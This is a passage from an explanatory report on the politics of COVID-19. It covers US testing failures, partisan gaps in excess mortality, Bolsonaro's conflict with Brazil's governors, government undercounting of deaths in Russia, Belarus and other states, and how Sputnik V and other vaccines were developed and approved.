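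*Are Populist Leaders Creating the Conditions for the Spread of COVID-19?* (McKee, Gugushvili and colleagues, 2020) added that populists tended to blame outsiders, such as immigrants or the Chinese government. It counted the leaders of the United States, Brazil, Russia, India and Britain among the worst performers. But it focused on the countries with the most cases, and most of those five have very large populations. A fair test would compare death rates and include countries whose leaders were not populists.

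### America's lost weeks

The United States lost most of February 2020 because it had hardly any working tests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, started developing one in mid-January. On 4 February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, authorised only the CDC's test, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Coronavirus Testing Delays in the United States* (2020). South Korea approved its first commercial test the same day.

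The CDC sent kits to every state that week, but state laboratories struggled to make them work, probably because one of the chemicals was contaminated. By mid-February only about half a dozen state and local laboratories had reliable tests, as Biesecker, Stobbe and Perrone reported for the Associated Press. The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, kept insisting that the test was very accurate. On 24 February the exasperated laboratories in effect asked the FDA to let them make their own. The CDC's test was the only one anyone could legally use until the FDA loosened its rules on 29 February, according to POGO's *CDC Whistleblower Identified the Fatal Flaw in Testing Years Ago*.

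*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, describes a lead laboratory with few resources and no written procedures for developing a test kit, and an agency with no common system for checking the quality of its laboratories' work. The CDC had a working kit by late February, within two months of China publishing the genome, which would have been respectable if other laboratories had been testing in the meantime.

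These faults had little to do with populism. A different president would have inherited the same laboratory and FDA rules, although a more worried one might have pressed the agencies to fix the problem sooner. On 26 February Trump said the country's 15 known cases would soon be close to zero, and there were too few tests for anyone to easily prove him wrong.

### Missing capacity or polarisation?

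Congress never set up a national commission on the pandemic, but a private body, the COVID Crisis Group, did much of the work. Philip Zelikow, a historian who had run the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, directed the group's 34 experts, who interviewed nearly 300 people. The group's *How America Lost the COVID-19 War* (Zelikow, 2023) argues that, contrary to what Americans think, incompetence did more to feed partisan politics than partisan politics did to cause the failure. Officials closed schools and businesses without a plan for what to do next, and a quarrel between "follow the science" and "open everything" took the place of a plan.

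Zelikow used testing as his example when Brangham and Norris interviewed him for *Comprehensive review of how U.S. handled pandemic lays out lessons learned*. Even with ten million tests in a warehouse, the government had not decided whether to use them to track the virus, protect nursing homes, reopen schools or reassure worried people at drive-through centres. Each use needs a different number of tests and different arrangements for approval and payment. One of the group's members called Trump a "comorbidity", a condition that makes another illness more deadly. Zelikow agreed that Trump had made things worse but thought the underlying weakness, the lack of a real national public health agency, was older.

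The American constitution leaves the states most of the power to close businesses or confine people, and local officials do much of the practical work. Paxton, a health security specialist who reviewed the group's report, says the country has about 2,800 local health departments. Half report to a central board, and no two have the same duties. The federal government could offer money and advice but could not simply order states and local departments to act. Trump also undermined that advice. On 17 April 2020, a day after the White House published guidelines for reopening in stages, he called on his followers to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia from their governors' restrictions.

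The group's best evidence against the partisan explanation, reported in CIDRAP's *High-level group distills failures, successes of US COVID response*, is that Republican and Democratic states took similar approaches to closing and reopening. According to a review in American Scientist, city governments also often adopted similar policies despite different rhetoric. But people's behaviour differed by party. *The health costs of losing political representation* cites a study of 15 million smartphones, in which people in Republican counties kept their distance less and those counties later had higher rates of infection and death. It also cites evidence that party was the most important predictor of whether people wore masks, whatever the local rules.

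The group's diagnosis therefore fits the testing failure and the long school closures better than it fits 2021. By that spring the government had solved its largest operational problem, with help from Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's vaccine programme. The deaths of Republicans and Democrats diverged once any adult who wanted a vaccine could get one.

Paxton accepts most of the group's argument but thinks it relies too much on experts and command structures. The successful school testing programmes the group describes, in San Antonio and Massachusetts, depended on volunteers and voluntary participation. A better-organised agency might still fail if people don't see its decisions as their own.

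### The partisan gap in deaths

Comparing Republican and Democratic counties cannot show whether Republicans themselves died more often, because the counties also differ in race, education and how rural they are. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) avoids this problem by matching 538,159 deaths from 2018 to 2021 with 2017 voter files in Florida and Ohio. It uses deaths in 2018 and 2019 to set a separate baseline for each party, age group and county.

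| Excess deaths as a share of expected deaths | Republicans | Democrats | Gap adjusted for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | +7.7 points |

The gap opened only after all adults could get vaccinated, and it was widest in counties with low vaccination rates. By late October 2021, 27 percent of American adults were still unvaccinated, and 60 percent of those were Republicans, according to an estimate cited in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*. The obvious explanation is that more Republicans refused the vaccine and died as a result.

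The gap came mainly from Ohio, and in Florida it was small and mostly not statistically significant. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. Wallace and colleagues had no record of who had been vaccinated, so they could not directly check whether vaccination explained the gap.

Another difficulty is that excess deaths include deaths from every cause. Elder and O'Brian (2026), in *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, followed a national sample of Americans born around 1980. From 2020 to 2022, 0.2 percent of those who called themselves very liberal died of internal causes, such as heart disease and cancer. The rate was 1.14 percentage points higher among the very conservative, and still 0.81 points higher when deaths from COVID-19 were excluded. Conservatives' health had been getting worse relative to liberals' since before the pandemic,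 and they had come to trust their doctors less. Some of the gap in Ohio could reflect this longer trend. But a slow decline would not produce a gap that appeared suddenly in the summer of 2021. The people in the sample were also in their early forties at most, an age at which few died of COVID-19, so vaccination remains the better explanation for older voters.

Politics may have contributed to deaths before the vaccines too. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that Democratic-leaning, internationally connected cities suffered first. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties. Wallace and colleagues found no gap in excess deaths between individual Republican and Democratic voters in Florida and Ohio in that period. Both results can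 be right if people of both parties faced more danger in places with loose rules. Those two states also may not be typical.

The timing also makes it hard to blame everything on Trump, who left office in January 2021, before most Americans could get a vaccine. *Politics in Public Health* found that the partisan gap in vaccination among people over 65 grew in the month after Joe Biden took office. Biden encouraged vaccination but could not easily persuade people who distrusted him.

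### Bolsonaro against the governors

Bolsonaro went further than Trump. In a televised address in March 2020 he compared the disease to "a little flu". He urged people to ignore lockdowns, resisted masks and was slow to buy vaccines. He fired his health minister in April 2020 over social distancing, and the replacement resigned within a month. Brazil had 23 percent more deaths than expected in 2020 and 44 percent more than expected in 2021.

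Most of Brazil's governors imposed restrictions without waiting for President Bolsonaro. João Doria closed nonessential businesses in São Paulo, the country's most populous state, from 24 March 2020. When Bolsonaro's government tried to keep control of such decisions, the Supreme Federal Court ruled in April that states and municipalities could set their own health measures. The ruling prevented the president from cancelling local lockdowns, but he could still tell people to ignore them.

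Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, cite research showing that Bolsonaro's words and actions substantially weakened social distancing in Brazil's municipalities. To test whether municipalities that voted for him had higher excess mortality, they compared his share of the first-round vote with each municipality's P-score, a measure of excess mortality, at the two national peaks of excess deaths in August 2020 and April 2021. They adjusted for poverty, economic output, health facilities, the Pentecostal share of the population and location, and allowed for unmeasured influences that neighbouring municipalities share.

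Each additional percentage point of the vote for Bolsonaro was associated with a P-score, a measure of excess mortality, 0.48 to 0.64 points higher. A town that gave him 20 points more of the vote than another would on average have excess mortality 10 to 13 points higher. Votes for the Workers' Party, his main rival, were mostly associated with lower excess mortality.

This correlation may not be causal. Lima and colleagues lacked up-to-date figures on age and sex, which affect both how people vote and how likely they are to die. Their data are for municipalities, not individuals, so they cannot show that the people who died had voted for Bolsonaro. Excess deaths were also associated with the share of Pentecostals in the 2010 census. Even if the correlation is causal, the simpler versions of their models explained only 2 to 4 percent of the variation between municipalities.

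Measuring the first wave in August could also exaggerate the link with Bolsonaro's vote, because it makes the north-east, where he was weakest, look less badly hit than it was. Cities in the north and north-east, such as Manaus and Fortaleza, had terrible first waves in April and May 2020, well before the national peak. The study of his effect on social distancing is better evidence that he did harm, because it concerns how people responded to what he said and did.

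### Populist governments compared

Bayerlein and colleagues tested their model on weekly data for 2020 from 42 countries, comprising the OECD's members and the large emerging economies. They classed 11 as populist: Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary, India, Israel, Mexico, Poland, Slovakia, Turkey, Britain and the United States. Excess mortality averaged 17.6 percent in the populist group and 8.2 percent in the rest. When they compared countries in the same part of the world in the same week, excess mortality was about 8 percentage points higher in the populist ones, with an uncertainty range of roughly 3 to 13. When they instead adjusted for wealth, age, health spending, electoral democracy and other factors, the gap was about 7 points.

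Bayerlein and colleagues have much weaker evidence for why this happened. Populist governments scored higher than the others on the Oxford tracker's index of containment and health measures. Bayerlein and colleagues argued that some of those measures served to entrench power, so they subtracted each government's score for violating democratic standards. Populist governments scored lower only after this adjustment, by 38 points to 44. But violating democratic standards, for example by censoring newspapers, does not undo a containment measure such as closing schools.

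The measure of public compliance has a similar flaw. People in the two groups moved around about equally. A difference appeared when the team multiplied movement by the share of positive tests, but that share rises wherever an epidemic is out of control, whatever people do.

The finding on deaths is stronger, but it is based on few countries. The study had no death data for India, and its data for Turkey covered only Istanbul. The list also omits Italy, where the largest governing party was the Five Star Movement, which many political scientists class as populist. Including Italy might have widened the gap, because its excess mortality was very high. But its government imposed one of the first national lockdowns in Europe, which does not fit the theory. Bayerlein and colleagues say that their design cannot establish cause.

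### Populists who took the virus seriously

Unlike Trump and Bolsonaro, some populist leaders took the threat seriously and gained credibility from doing so, and a few used it to consolidate their power, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Pandemic Populism*. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, restricted movement in March 2020 and then had parliament let him rule by decree with no end date. The Czech government under Andrej Babiš was among the first in Europe to require everyone to wear masks. Both countries had a mild first wave that spring. In August Babiš weakened his health minister's plan to bring masks back, and the Czech autumn wave was one of the worst in Europe.

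Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi locked down the whole country in March 2020 with four hours' notice, which stranded millions of migrant workers. By early 2021 he was declaring success, and that spring his party held mass election rallies as the Delta variant spread. In the IHME estimates used by Baum and colleagues, India's cumulative excess deaths rose from 77 per 100,000 people in December 2020 to 252 a year later. Modi had not denied the danger at the start, so his failure looks more like overconfidence after an early success, which also hurt governments that are not usually called populist.

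Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, was a left-wing populist who told people in March 2020 to keep hugging each other and later rarely wore a mask. His government tested little and imposed few compulsory restrictions, and Mexico had one of the highest excess death rates in the world. Playing down the virus was therefore not limited to the right. The worst records among populist governments in 2020 seem to be linked more to playing down the virus than to populism itself, since other populist governments did better.

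### The leader, the regime and the checks

Leaders clearly mattered, but some countries without populist leaders also had very high death tolls. In the IHME estimates, Spain's toll by December 2022 was about as high as America's, and South Africa's, at 525 per 100,000 people, was well above Brazil's 373. Changing the leader was not enough to prevent many more deaths in America. The toll there rose by almost 200 per 100,000 between December 2020 and December 2021, and Biden was president for most of that year, though he took office at the height of the winter wave and then faced a more dangerous variant.

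Regime type explains little of the difference between Bolsonaro and Ardern, who both led democracies. It matters more for what happened after a leader chose denial. Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus and John Magufuli in Tanzania also dismissed the virus, and both hid deaths from it. Bolsonaro faced governors who could close a major city against his wishes and a court that would protect them, but Lukashenko and Magufuli did not. Brazil's local restrictions probably saved many lives, but no study cited here measures how many.

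These checks worked better at stopping a president from doing harm than at making him take useful action. A court could protect São Paulo's lockdown, but governors could not easily make up for the lack of a national testing programme or a timely vaccine order. In the United States, the division of powers let governors act without Trump, but it also left 2,800 health departments without common direction.

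Elections were a slower check, and a weaker one than theory predicts. Trump lost in November 2020 and Bolsonaro in October 2022, both fairly narrowly. Lima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between Bolsonaro's 2018 and 2022 votes across municipalities, and concluded that his supporters had stayed loyal despite the deaths. The correlation shows only that his support kept the same geographical pattern, which could happen even if he lost a little everywhere. His first-round share did fall, from 46 to 43 percent. That is a small loss given so many deaths, and some of it surely had other causes.

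Brazil's checks and balances were most effective at keeping COVID-19 figures public. In June 2020 the health ministry removed cumulative case and death totals from its website. Rival news organisations worked together to collect the figures directly from the states, and within days a Supreme Court judge ordered the ministry to restore the totals.

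## Death counts in Russia, Belarus and other states that underreported

Brazil's health ministry could hide its running totals for only a few days, but the governments of Russia and Belarus published misleading death counts for much longer. Such figures distort comparisons of regimes. Autocracies appeared to do better than democracies in official statistics, but Neumayer and Plümper found no such advantage in excess mortality.

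### How governments lower a count

It is hard to hide that somebody has died. Registering a death stops a pension and lets the family claim an inheritance, so several offices soon have a record of it. The cause of death is much easier to change. In Russia it rarely has legal consequences, and families often pay little attention to it, according to Kofanov, Kozlov and colleagues (2022), in *Encouraged to Cheat?*

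A government can also undercount deaths by testing few people and counting only those who test positive. Egypt's official figures excluded positive results from private laboratories, and the government mostly reserved its own tests for severe cases in its hospitals. By November 2020 Egypt had reported about 6,600 deaths, while excess mortality was about 87,000, according to DW's *Authoritarian states obscuring COVID death tolls* (2021).

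Some Russian regions reassigned COVID-19 deaths to other causes. *Information Manipulation and Repression* (Sonin and Lamberova, 2022) draws on Russian investigative journalism to list nine regions, including Tatarstan and Bashkortostan, where excess deaths were 20 to 120 times the reported COVID-19 deaths. Doctors there were advised to record pneumonia, thrombosis or another condition as the cause of death.

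Russia had two official totals for 2020. The national virus response centre reported 57,015 deaths, while Rosstat, the state statistics agency, counted 163,325 from preliminary death certificates, according to *Excess mortality in Russia and its regions compared to high income countries*. Rosstat's total included 58,499 people for whom COVID-19 was only a contributing cause, so its broader definition accounts for a little over half of the difference. The government advertised the lower count on national television and recognised only that count as legitimate. Anyone who published a different estimate risked a heavy fine or up to five years in prison.

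Tanzania stopped counting COVID-19 deaths. In May 2020 President John Magufuli claimed that a papaya and a goat had tested positive for the virus, and the government suspended the head of the national laboratory. The official toll stayed at 21 deaths for more than a year, until Samia Suluhu Hassan, who became president after Magufuli died, resumed reporting. Tanzania registered only a minority of deaths even before the pandemic, so nobody can use its records to work out how many people the virus killed.

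Turkey kept reporting COVID-19 deaths but indefinitely postponed the figures that outsiders needed to check them. It was due to publish monthly deaths from all causes for 2020 by the end of June 2021, but cited "difficulties" that it did not explain. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told DW that excess mortality in Istanbul and other big cities was probably very large. The delay is suspicious but doesn't prove that Turkey was hiding deaths, because honest statisticians can also miss a deadline in a pandemic.

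### What leaked out of Belarus

Belarus never imposed a lockdown, and before 18 August 2021 it never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day. It also stopped publishing deaths from all causes. By December 2020 its statistics agency had still not released the totals for April to June, although the government had already given them to the United Nations, which published them. The newspaper Nasha Niva noticed the UN figures, according to iSANS, a research network critical of the government.

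In *Excess mortality in Belarus during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Kirpich, Shishkin and colleagues (2022) compared the UN figures with forecasts based on earlier years. Some of their models also allowed for the growing number of people over 65. They estimated that 29 to 39 percent more people died in Belarus in June 2020 than expected. The excess was 5 percent in Poland and Ukraine, 8 percent in Russia, and 11 percent in Lithuania and Latvia.

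The UN's monthly figures end there, so later estimates depend on leaks. Mediazona (2021), an independent news outlet, obtained records from registry offices and hospitals in Minsk, which has about a fifth of the country's population. The hacker group Cyberpartisans took a much larger set of records, covering 1.4 million people who had died since 2010, from the government's passport database. They gave it to the news network Current Time, whose count appears in Charter97's *Excess Mortality In Belarus Over Year Of Epidemic*.

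| Period | Official COVID-19 deaths in Belarus | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 157 | 2,953 to 3,690 |
| 2020 | 1,433 | about 5,000 in Minsk alone |
| March 2020 to March 2021 | about 2,200 | more than 32,000 |

The last official figure is a conversion of the 235 deaths per million given in *Evaluating the direct effect of vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions*.

The hackers oppose the Belarusian government and have a motive to make it look bad, so Current Time tested their claim. It gave them the names and birth dates of two Belarusians who had agreed to take part, and within minutes the hackers sent back both people's full passport details. The database's death counts also closely matched the official totals for the years before the pandemic. About a fifth of the entries had no date of death, so Current Time used the date of registration, which could move some deaths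 from one month to another but would hardly account for 32,000 deaths.

Part of the gap may come from how doctors filled in death certificates. When a patient with a chronic illness died of complications from COVID-19, Belarusian certificates named the chronic illness, according to the opposition news site Charter97. Doctors might do this out of habit rather than to deceive. The best evidence of deceit in Belarus is that officials had higher figures than they published. Mediazona found that the authorities' internal records had more infections and deaths for Minsk alone than the health ministry had announced for the whole country.

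### Suspicious digits and smooth series

Researchers have also looked for signs of invention in the published numbers themselves. One test uses Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in many kinds of data:

- Share of numbers beginning with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30 percent of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. For example, when cases grow at a steady rate, they have to double to get from 100 to 200 but rise by only 11 percent to get from 900 to 1,000, so the count begins with 1 for much longer than it begins with 9. People who make up figures tend to use the first digits more evenly. *Elections and (mis)reporting of COVID-19 mortality* (Kpeli, Schulze and Zakharov, 2024) reports that Adam and Tsarsitalidou used the law to link misreporting to autocracy.

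Benford's law only works well for numbers that range widely, for example from tens to tens of thousands, and daily deaths in most countries don't. Belarus's reported daily deaths never went above 11, and a series that narrow would deviate from the law even if every figure were accurate. A government that stops an outbreak early may also fail the test, because its numbers stay within a narrow range. The test also misses some kinds of fraud. If officials report a third of the deaths every day, the first digits follow the law about as well as those of the true figures would. Sonin and Lamberova found a similar pattern in several Russian regions, where the official figure differed from excess mortality by a constant factor.

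Another test is whether daily death counts vary too little. If people die independently and the average is 10 deaths a day, chance alone will produce days with 6 deaths and days with 14. The count should be 9, 10 or 11 on only about 36 percent of days, so a whole month of such counts would be almost impossible. Counts in real epidemics vary even more, because infections cluster and offices report fewer deaths at weekends.

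Belarus's reported case counts look suspiciously flat, almost never exceeding 200 per million people until a peak in March 2022. The hacked records imply an average of more than 80 excess deaths a day in the first year, while the ministry never announced more than 11 deaths in a day. A shortage of tests can also flatten a series, because laboratories that can process only a fixed number of samples will find a similar number of cases each day. A flat series is therefore a reason to check other records, but it does not prove fraud.

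### Inability or intent

To measure misreporting worldwide, Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, collected death records by hand for 134 countries. Some of the records came from local journalists who had used freedom of information laws. These countries reported 5.08 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, but Karlinsky and Shayo estimate that there were 12.47 million. They conclude that between 45 and 55 percent of the governments misreported, nearly always by making the crisis look milder.

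Karlinsky and Shayo adjusted for limits on what a government could have known, such as poor diagnostics, lack of access to hospitals and staff shortages, to separate inability from intent. If such limits were the main cause of misreporting, countries with similar health systems should have similar gaps in their death counts, whatever their politics. Karlinsky and Shayo found that these limits could not account for most of the misreporting.

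Governments misreported more where they faced fewer social and institutional constraints, and limits on the executive's power seemed to matter most. They misreported less where the public was better able to notice, judging by education and internet access (Gizmodo, *Roughly Half the World’s Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*). Countries with a communist past misreported more. Culture and economic motives, such as protecting tourism, explained less of the misreporting. *Gaps Between Official and Excess Covid-19 Mortality Measures* (Aizenman, Cukierman and colleagues, 2022) had similarly found a lower ratio of excess to official deaths in countries with more "voice and accountability", a measure of how freely citizens can choose and criticise their government.

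Karlinsky and Shayo do not claim that these constraints cause honesty. The undercounting that remains after adjusting for capacity is also not purely deceit. They point out that some health systems record COVID-19 as the cause of death only when they are certain of it. This breaks the WHO's guidelines and lowers the count, but it need not be intended to mislead. The adjustment can also hide deceit, because a government may choose to test little to avoid finding deaths and would then appear to lack the capacity to count them.

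Egypt shows how hard it is to tell deliberate undercounting from a lack of capacity. Karlinsky told DW that Egypt's undercount was probably deliberate because the country has a fairly robust system for registering deaths. But a country that can register deaths may still lack the resources to diagnose their causes, as Peru's early undercount showed. Stronger evidence that Egypt undercounted deliberately is that its official figures excluded positive results from tests that private laboratories had already done.

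Several democracies undercounted heavily. India had competitive elections and a large independent press, yet it attributed fewer than half a million deaths to COVID-19 by the end of 2021, about a tenth of the WHO's estimate of its excess deaths, which the Indian government disputed. In the United States, most scientists think the official toll is too low because doctors and coroners assigned some COVID-19 deaths to other causes, as a team of American researchers explained in Fortune (2023). Sonin and Lamberova put the American and British gaps at about a tenth of Russia's or less.

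The largest gaps between excess deaths and official COVID-19 deaths were in undemocratic states. By mid-2021 excess deaths were about 100 times the official toll in Tajikistan, 51 times in Nicaragua and 31 times in Uzbekistan, according to figures from Karlinsky and Kobak that DW published. In Austria, Belgium, France and Germany, excess deaths were lower than the official toll. Tajikistan is poor, and poverty surely explains some of its gap. Poverty is a much less plausible explanation in Belarus, which had universal health care and reported its total deaths normally until the pandemic began.

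### Do elections make governments more honest?

A government facing an election has a reason to hide deaths, but also a reason to avoid being caught hiding them. Karlinsky and Shayo found more misreporting in countries that held elections during the pandemic, while Kpeli and colleagues found less misreporting by governments with a presidential election coming up.

The study covered 94 countries in 2020, 24 of which were due to elect a president in the next two years. Election dates were set before anyone knew about the virus, so these 24 countries should otherwise resemble the rest, and they roughly did on measures such as wealth, age and number of doctors. Their reporting gap was smaller than that of the other countries by 1.6 to 1.9 percent of a normal year's deaths. This difference is substantial, since excess mortality in the whole sample averaged about 11 percent. Parliamentary elections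 had no such effect.

Kpeli and colleagues attribute the result entirely to the more democratic countries, where voters can punish a government for lying. They support this with Gallup polls showing that greater undercounting went with lower trust in government, but only in relatively democratic countries. But their evidence that democracies differ from other states is weak. With V-Dem's democracy index, the difference in the effect of elections could easily be due to chance. With the EIU's index, the difference is larger but still not statistically significant by the usual standard.

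The two studies may disagree because they cover different elections. Kpeli and colleagues left out every country that voted in 2020, partly because voting can spread the virus, while Karlinsky and Shayo included them. A government facing an election within weeks may gamble that nobody will discover the true toll before the vote, while one with a year or two to go has more reason to fear exposure. If so, both results could be correct, but neither study tests this explanation directly. The studies also differ in the regimes they cover, since Kpeli and colleagues excluded autocracies that hold no elections.

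### Russia's governors

Researchers can compare Russia's regional governors with one another because they all worked under the same national laws. On 2 April 2020 President Vladimir Putin let them choose their own measures against the virus. Voters formally elect governors every five years, but the Kremlin almost always decides who stays in office, so a governor worried about losing the job has to please Putin more than the public.

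That spring Putin needed the epidemic to look under control. He had planned an April referendum on constitutional changes that would let him run for president again, but postponed it to the week ending on 1 July because of the virus. Kofanov and colleagues compared 43 regions whose governors were due for election by 2022 with 42 whose governors were due later. The election timetable largely follows from decisions made in the 1990s, so it should be unrelated to how hard the virus hit a region.

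From April to June, Russian regions with an election approaching reported far fewer COVID-19 deaths than other regions did at the same level of excess mortality. The gap equaled 61 percent of the average reported rate. Better policy cannot explain it, because these regions did not have lower excess mortality or fewer deaths among medical staff, and their governors had not introduced more restrictions. After the referendum, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. This timing is good evidence that governors were responding to what the Kremlin wanted. It also shows why elections do not necessarily encourage honest reporting when voters do not decide the result.

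Political competition seemed to make regional figures more accurate. Sonin and Lamberova examined how closely official deaths followed excess deaths each month in 83 regions. Their measure of regional institutions covers party competition, the rights of the opposition in regional parliaments, the independence of deputies and local self-government. For every 100 additional excess deaths, their coefficients imply about 30 additional official deaths in a region with fairly weak institutions (at the 25th percentile) and 39 in a region with fairly strong ones (at the 75th). The figure was about 37 where United Russia, Putin's party, held 66 percent of the seats in the regional parliament, and about 25 where it held 82 percent.

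In Sonin and Lamberova's regressions, regions where more people worked for non-governmental organisations did not report deaths significantly more honestly, although the paper's abstract and their summary for the Cato Institute say that civil society also helped limit manipulation. Those regions did have fewer prosecutions under a public health law that the authorities used mostly against protesters, some of whom had stood alone and worn masks. The measure of civil society dates from 2013, so it may be too crude to detect an effect on the death counts. The result for institutions may reflect better laboratories and pathologists in better-governed regions rather than less manipulation.

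Russian governors who hid deaths may have made people less careful. Sonin and Lamberova used an index from the Russian technology company Yandex, which measures how much people in a city have reduced their daily activity. People stayed at home more when official deaths rose, but seemed to respond little to excess deaths, which the state media did not publicise and which became known only after a delay. However, the statistical link is weak in the simplest version of the model, and officials may have tightened restrictions when they announced more deaths.

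The deception became easier to see on 10 July 2020, nine days after the referendum ended, when Rosstat published total deaths by region for May. Two weeks later the Levada Center, an independent pollster, asked 1,617 Russians whether they trusted the official information about the virus. Among people with a university degree, trust was lower in regions where the new figures revealed more undercounting. Kofanov and colleagues also found that official death counts had less effect on whether people in those regions stayed at home. Fatigue probably explains some of the general decline in caution that summer, but it does not explain why the response weakened most in the regions that had undercounted deaths the most.

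## Vaccines from democracies and autocracies

On 11 August 2020, just after Russians had learned how far the official figures understated deaths, President Putin announced that the country had approved a vaccine, Sputnik V. Scientists had tested it on 76 people. It later did very well in a large trial, but the way Russia approved it made many people doubt it. Inventing a vaccine, proving that it works and getting it to the people who need it most are different tasks, and few governments did all of them well.

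### Inventing the vaccines

Most COVID-19 vaccines train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The German company BioNTech, with its American partner Pfizer, and the American company Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries genetic instructions for the body's cells to make the protein. The University of Oxford and the drug company AstraZeneca put the gene for the protein into a harmless carrier virus. Moscow's Gamaleya institute did much the same for Sputnik V, but with a different carrier virus for each dose. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies* explains that switching carriers stops immunity to the first from weakening the second dose. The Chinese companies Sinovac and Sinopharm used a much older method, growing the coronavirus itself and killing it.

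Trials measure how much less often vaccinated volunteers fall ill:

- Efficacy = 100 × (1 − rate of illness with the vaccine ÷ rate of illness without it)

| Vaccine | Method | Efficacy in large trials |
|---|---|---|
| BioNTech-Pfizer | mRNA | about 95% |
| Moderna | mRNA | about 95% |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | one carrier virus | 70.4% |
| Sputnik V | two carrier viruses | 91.6% |
| CoronaVac (Sinovac) | killed virus | 50.7% in Brazil, 65.3% in Indonesia, 83.5% in Turkey |

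The mRNA figures come from *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The figures for the carrier-virus vaccines come from *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19*. *Effectiveness of CoronaVac among healthcare workers* cites the Brazilian trial of CoronaVac, and *Effectiveness of inactivated SARS-CoV-2 vaccine (CoronaVac) on intensive care unit survival* cites the other two. CoronaVac's results vary so much partly because trials differ in method. The Brazilian one counted even mild illness, which vaccines prevent less well than severe illness. The table is therefore a rough guide, although the mRNA vaccines were clearly better than CoronaVac at preventing infection.

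The United States spent heavily to speed up development. A company normally waits for trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because a failed vaccine would make the investment worthless. Under Operation Warp Speed, launched in May 2020, the government took on much of that risk. It paid some companies to start manufacturing while trials were running. It also backed several technologies so that the program could continue if a candidate failed, as it did when Merck abandoned one in January 2021. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and officials required suppliers to serve vaccine makers first.

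The US government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and eventually committed more than $30 billion, according to a Reuters story carried by Rappler. The programme missed its production target of 300 million doses in all. Companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. But Americans got their first doses on 14 December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the genome.

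Autocracies also put public money into vaccines. Live Science's *Russia approves 'Sputnik V' COVID-19 vaccine with little human testing* reports that Russia's state investment fund paid for Sputnik V. In China, the state owns Sinopharm. America's advantage was that it could pay for half a dozen candidates at once and had companies able to develop them.

### Proving that they worked

America's FDA required evidence from a phase 3 trial before it would authorise a vaccine for emergency use. In this last and largest stage of testing, researchers give thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, then wait until enough of them have caught the virus to compare the two groups. The FDA authorised the two mRNA vaccines in December 2020, after researchers had monitored volunteers for side effects for about two months. President Trump had wanted a vaccine before the November election, so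 he had as much reason to hurry as Putin did, but the FDA kept to its standard.

Russia approved Sputnik V the day before its phase 3 trial was due to start. Russia had published no results from animals or people, according to Chemistry World's *Sputnik V to be approved without large human trial data*. Svetlana Zavidova, who heads a Russian association of clinical trial organisations, feared that the approval would damage trials of other vaccines in the country (Callaway, 2020, *Russia’s Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety*). Chumakov, a Russian scientist, told the Pulitzer Center that approving the vaccine was "really a gamble" and that Russia had few virologists left to question the decision.

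The gamble saved Russia little time, since the government did not plan to begin a national rollout until January 2021. In November 2020, two days after Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90 percent effective, the Russian vaccine's developers announced 92 percent efficacy. Many scientists were sceptical. *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* notes that the full interim results did not appear until February 2021. *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that critics also found suspicious repetition in the data from the earlier, smaller trials. According to *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19*, the developers had not published the efficacy trial's protocol, which sets out in advance how researchers will judge success.

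Foreign governments wanted the vaccine despite the distrust. Within days of the approval, Russia reported advance orders for a billion doses. But the European Union's regulator was still reviewing Sputnik V well into 2021. *Cross-country evidence on the role of national governance in boosting COVID-19 vaccination* found that Sputnik V went to worse-governed countries than Pfizer's vaccine did. Many of those countries had few other vaccines to choose from.

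Russia had its own vaccine but vaccinated its population more slowly in 2021 than most of western Europe did. The vaccine's early approval probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because Russians also had good reason to distrust what officials told them about deaths.

Openness about vaccines did not depend only on regime type. China began vaccinating selected groups in July 2020, before its large trials had finished. But Sinovac published its trial protocol, as the big Western companies did, while Sinopharm did not, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry’s Engagement in the Global Equitable Distribution of COVID-19 Vaccines*. China had too few infections for a phase 3 trial, so Sinovac tested CoronaVac abroad, where scientists and regulators saw the results. AstraZeneca caused confusion in November 2020 by announcing that a lower dose had worked better than the full one, but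 outsiders could at least see that the result was odd and demand an explanation.

### Protecting the oldest people

China had fully vaccinated one billion people by September 2021, according to *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Few governments could have organised that. However, China vaccinated working-age adults first, and many of its oldest people were still unvaccinated or without a booster when the Omicron variant arrived. It also never approved foreign mRNA vaccines for the general public, although it eventually allowed them for foreigners living in China.

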